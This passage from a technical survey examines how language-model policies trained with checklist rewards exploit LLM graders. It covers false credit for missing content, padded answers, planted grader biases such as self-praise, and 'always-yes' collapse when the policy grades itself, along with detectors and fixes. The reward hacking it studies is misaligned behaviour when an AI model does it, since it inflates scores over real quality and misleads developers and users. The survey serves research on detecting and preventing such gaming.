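where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing. The discrimination $a_j$ determines how sharply the chance rises around that point. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the item, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all of a response's verdicts, given a prior centered on zero.

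Consider a checklist with an easy, a medium and a hard item, at difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. With every discrimination and the prior's variance set to 1, the rewards are:

| Items passed | Share of items | Item-response reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium | 0.67 | +0.34 |
| Medium and hard | 0.67 | +0.25 |
| Hard only | 0.33 | −0.25 |
| Easy only | 0.33 | −0.34 |

A response that passes only the hard item scores higher than one that passes only the easy item. But among responses that pass two items, one that misses the easy item scores lower than one that misses the hard item, because a good response should rarely fail the easy one.

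The method's main assumption, that all items reflect a single underlying quality, is a doubtful fit for instruction following. Avoiding commas and writing for a ten-year-old are largely separate skills. The user also wants both, regardless of how much either reveals about the response as a whole. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that several quality scores could handle checklists with tradeoffs.

Tests of the method mostly used medical and scientific checklists. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the average share of items met was 1.7 points higher than with an ordinary weighted sum. With two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result comes from one training run, so the evidence that the method produces better policies is weak.

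The savings in grading are more convincing. In the tested groups, between 52% and 81% of items got the same verdict for every response, so they had no effect on the ranking under a weighted sum. The item-response model can estimate in advance which items will best separate the current responses, and the grader can skip the others. When the grader checked only half of the items this way, the average score was within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with full grading, and each training step on the medical and science data took about a quarter less time. When the researchers instead chose half of the items at random for the weighted sum, the average share of items met fell by 2.3 points.

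## How trained models exploit language-model graders

A policy can learn to pass rule-based checks with a useless answer, and it can also exploit a language-model grader that scores responses against a checklist. The grader may mark an item as met when it isn't, so the policy is rewarded for content it never wrote. The checklist may also leave out something that matters, so the policy can raise its score with a worse answer even when every verdict is correct. A more accurate grader reduces the first problem but not the second.

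Much of the evidence comes from medical and science questions, and only some of the experiments below use an instruction-following benchmark. The rewards work the same way in instruction following, but the effects may be larger or smaller.

### When the grader accepts too much

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to distinguish grader errors from omissions in the checklist. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on RubricHub checklists for medical and science questions, once per subject with each of two graders, GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same checklist items on held-out prompts, but its grades were not used in training.

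On the untrained policy's responses, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of items in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it mostly erred by accepting incorrect responses. In science, it wrongly accepted 19.8% of all items and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

Every 25 steps, the researchers measured how much of the policy's new credit was undeserved. Their exploitation rate is

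$$E = \frac{\sum w\, N J}{\sum w\, N}$$

where the sums run over all items and $w$ is an item's weight. $N$ is 1 if the training grader accepts the item now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 points when they trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini.

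These rates cover only new credit, so they don't show that most of what the policy learned was worthless. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising. The HealthBench score rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain, not the 25% that the paper states. With gpt-oss-120b as the grader, the policy reached 0.316 on HealthBench by step 450.

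The panel is an imperfect reference. On separate responses with expert labels, its members had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3, while gpt-oss-120b scored about 80 and GPT-4o-mini about 75. Some of the apparent exploitation of gpt-oss-120b may be ordinary disagreement between equally good graders. The steep rise with GPT-4o-mini is harder to explain by such disagreement.

Mahmoud and colleagues also had a language model classify 53,447 wrongly credited items. The grader's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

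- It accepted an item with several parts when the response met only some of them (36.0%).
- It treated something the response only implied, or didn't mention at all, as if the response had stated it (34.6%).
- It accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of a specific claim (29.4%).

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. In 32.9% of all cases, the item joined two requirements and the response met only one. Putting a single requirement in each item should help with those cases, although the study doesn't test this.

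### Finding a stopping point without a panel

A developer with a weak grader could stop training when real quality peaks, but the training reward doesn't show when that happens. Running a panel of frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a diagnostic called the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes 10 responses to each prompt with the checklist included in its system prompt. The researchers then compute each response's average log-probability per token twice, once with the checklist in the prompt and once without it. The gap is the average difference:

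$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $C$ the checklist and $y$ a response written with the checklist. The gap is usually negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the checklist what it would write with it.

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training reward was still rising when training ended. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score (out of 100), while stopping at the training reward's peak lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. The gap therefore works well as a diagnostic, but early stopping gains little in these runs, and a better grader helps much more.

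The gap also can't detect a bad checklist, because it measures progress toward responses written to satisfy that checklist. In the runs with gpt-oss-120b, the gap kept closing while the answers got worse in ways the checklist didn't cover.

### When the checklist leaves something out

For 500 medical prompts, the panel compared the untrained model's answers with those of the policy that had trained with gpt-oss-120b. It made each comparison once with the checklist and once without it. Both methods produced a clear majority verdict on 432 prompts. With the checklist, the panel preferred the trained policy on 373 of them (86%). Without the checklist, it preferred the untrained model on 355 (82%). (The paper's text gives 85.8% and 78.4%, which don't match these counts.)

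The panel's ratings without the checklist show what went wrong:

| Quality (1–7) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In these checklists, 90.2% of the weight was on things a response should contain and only 8.6% on things it should avoid, such as false statements. During training, the share of wanted content that the policy included rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" items it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers that scored higher made more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion of false claims barely changed, so the policy seems to have added errors mainly by writing more.

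A checklist of facts favors longer responses because they have more chances to include each fact. Training on rule-based checks, however, often shortens responses. Checklists for everyday instructions usually have more limits and prohibitions than checklists of facts, so they may cause less padding. For example, Rao and Callison-Burch's policy wrote shorter responses after training on AdvancedIF checklists.

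The comparison may overstate the decline. When judging without a checklist, the panel was told to rate a list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which probably favored the untrained model. On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, perhaps because answers to these prompts grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues instead connect the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced checklists, but the policy never trained on those, and the judges who gave the ratings didn't see them.

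A better grader reduced this damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The obvious remedy is to add items about what to avoid. RLCF does this with a universal item against off-topic and excessive information. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the remedy but don't test it. It could backfire, as items that subtract points for mistakes did for Li and colleagues.

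### Credit for missing content

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether a grader's credit depends on the content a rubric item requires. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and whether this varies by region. One item requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the item as met anyway. Fan and Yoon call this "vacuous credit".

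For the test, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit removed everything that met the item and kept the generic statements. The other removed generic statements and kept the required content. The table shows how often the item kept its credit:

| Grader | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
|---|---|---|
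| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If GPT-5.5 had removed all the required content, a reliable grader would keep almost no credit in the middle column. Any content it missed would inflate these numbers, but the edits would have to be very poor to explain 82%.

Wrongly marking a single checklist item as met can reverse a GRPO update. Suppose a policy writes four responses to the sky instruction, and the checklist requires an explanation, language for a ten-year-old and no commas. The last response is "The sky is blue because of some amazing science." It meets only the last two items, but the grader also accepts it as an explanation. The grader's other verdicts are correct, and the reward is the share of items it marks as met.

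| Response | Items met | Correct advantage | Items credited | Actual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets everything | 3 | +1.73 | 3 | +1.00 |
| Good explanation with a comma | 2 | −0.58 | 2 | −1.00 |
| Good explanation, too technical | 2 | −0.58 | 2 | −1.00 |
| No explanation | 2 | −0.58 | 3 | +1.00 |

Training should make the empty response less likely, but the false credit reinforces it as strongly as the perfect one and penalizes the two real explanations more heavily. If the perfect response were another near miss with two items, correct grading would give no training signal, while the false credit would give the empty response an advantage of +1.73.

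In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the grader gives each checklist item three scores from 0 to 1: whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so the empty response above would get a 0 if it scored 0.9 for satisfaction and 0 for content. The same grader gives all three scores, so it could still make the same mistake in each. To guard against this, the full method also has a small separate model answer factual questions using only the response. The method revises the checklist during training as well.

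In an ablation with Qwen3-4B, removing MetaRubric's evidence checks lowered accuracy on HealthBench-Hard by 1.22 points. The full method beat ordinary GRPO by 2.5 to 3.2 points across three policies. But Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, achieved most of this gain without MetaRubric's changes to the reward, and scored slightly higher than MetaRubric with Qwen3-4B (13.28 against 13.02). Each result comes from one training run. The evidence checks are sensible, but they haven't yet shown a large benefit, and none of these tests measures instruction following.

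### Planting a bias in the grader

A real grader can have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL that adds a known one. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's score and $b$ is 1 if another judge finds a planted feature in the response. "Clean" only means that the score doesn't include the planted bonus, since the ordinary judge may have biases of its own.

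The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, the instruction-following data for VerIF, and on HealthBench. In each run, they planted one of four biases, which favored certain words, warm closing phrases, praise for the response itself, or a three-part format. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were closing phrases on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench.

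Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the bonus had clearly separated the training reward from the clean score and the planted feature was common among high-scoring responses. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means that good responses were more likely to have it.

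| Training data | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

On both datasets, hacking started earlier when the feature was correlated with good responses. This makes sense because training then reinforces the feature along with the good answers that contain it. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a bias can stay hidden for hundreds of steps. A short trial run with a new grader may therefore miss hacking that a longer one would reveal.

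The policy usually exploited a bias quickly after finding it. The three-part format spread more slowly, perhaps because it was harder to write. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%.

These runs provide the most direct evidence here of harm to instruction following. Qwen3-4B scored 31.7% on IFBench before training and 33.3% after training on VerInstruct without a planted bias. Its score fell to 27.3% with either the word bias or the format bias, and to 23.7% with the self-praise bias, which is 24 fewer of the benchmark's 300 prompts than before training. The harm didn't show up on Arena-Hard, where the self-praising policy scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 before training. But the planted bonus is large, so real biases may cause less damage.

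### Detecting exploitation from the training log

Wang and colleagues also built RHDA, an agent that looks for hacking in a training log. It is a language model with tools for reading responses from different training steps and analyzing them in Python. It can read the prompts, responses, checklists and total rewards, but not the clean score or the planted bonus. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and narrows down when the change began.

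The best version of RHDA found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the format run, where the estimate was 82 steps late but still within the range that the different thresholds produced. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected hacking in all six runs when it ran on the same language model, but its average error was 33 steps. A simpler monitor that read samples from individual steps missed hacking in three. The comparison covers only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't measure false alarms. RHDA reports hacking but doesn't change the reward.

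There is a limit to what any detector can learn from a log. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze a pass/fail grader that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the grader accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Training raises $p$, but the share of correct responses is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while $q$ rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward goes up and the share of correct responses falls from 0.40 to 0.32. In general, correctness falls when

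$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

where the dots mark rates of change over training.

The log shows $p$ but not $q$. The same prompts, responses and verdicts could come from a task on which every accepted response is correct, so a detector needs other information to tell whether any accepted responses are wrong. For the same reason, a penalty for drifting from the starting policy can't guarantee fewer wrong responses without also losing correct ones.

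This is consistent with RHDA's results because RHDA's language model brings outside information, namely its own knowledge of what a good response looks like. But a detector with the same blind spots as the grader could miss the problem. Moya and colleagues show that correctness labels for some accepted responses can fix this. They use these labels to construct a correction that makes wrong responses less likely and correct ones more likely, if it is strong enough to outweigh the faulty reward.

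### When the policy grades itself

Developers can avoid running a separate grader by having the policy grade its own responses. *Soft-SVeRL* tests this with Command R7B, the same policy that improved on IFEval with an external grader. Using a fixed copy of the untrained policy as the grader did not help. When the grader instead shared the policy's weights as it trained, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400.

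A policy trained against a fixed grader can raise its reward only by writing responses that the grader already scores highly. If the policy and grader share weights, an update can also raise the reward by making the grader more lenient, and nothing in the objective favors better answers over easier grading. As the grader accepts more responses, good and bad ones earn the same reward and the learning signal disappears, which the Cohere researchers call "always-yes collapse". The policy and grader also start with the same blind spots, so the grader tends to be overconfident about exactly the mistakes that the policy makes.

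The researchers combined four measures against collapse:

- **Several votes.** The policy grades each item three or eight times, which reduces random errors. This doesn't help if the grader is consistently too generous.
- **Labelled examples.** The policy also trains on grading tasks with known answers and earns a reward for the correct verdict. This gives it an outside standard, but someone has to supply the labels.
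- **Replay.** The policy's recent responses become new grading examples. An item gets the label "yes" if at least 75% of the votes were "yes", and "no" if at most 37.5% were. The researchers discard anything in between. These examples match what the policy currently writes, but the labels come from its own votes and can repeat its mistakes.
- **A penalty on generous grading.** If the policy's own votes find that a response fails at least one item, training discourages every "yes" vote on that response. This also discourages correct "yes" votes on the items that the response did meet, which may be why a strong penalty worked less well.

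The objective is the reward for good responses plus a weighted reward for accurate grading, minus the weighted penalty. The table shows the results after 100 steps:

| Training | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 |
| Labelled examples, three votes, strong penalty (weight 0.5) | 74.8 |
| Labelled examples, three votes, weak penalty (weight 0.1) | 75.6 |
| Labelled examples and replay, three votes | 76.3 |
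| Labelled examples and replay, eight votes | 77.0 |

Weakening the penalty, adding replay and increasing the number of votes each added 0.7 or 0.8 points. If these are prompt-level scores, each gain is about four prompts, too few to show that the change helps. The total gain of 3.1 points is about 17 prompts. All four runs used labelled examples and some penalty, so the results don't show how much either contributes.

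The stabilized runs also lasted only 100 steps, while the collapse took place over 400. They show that self-grading can improve a policy for a short time, but they don't show that these measures prevent collapse in a long run. The policy gained much more with gpt-oss-20b as an external grader, although that run was longer. Self-grading therefore makes most sense for a developer who has labelled grading examples but no access to a stronger grader.
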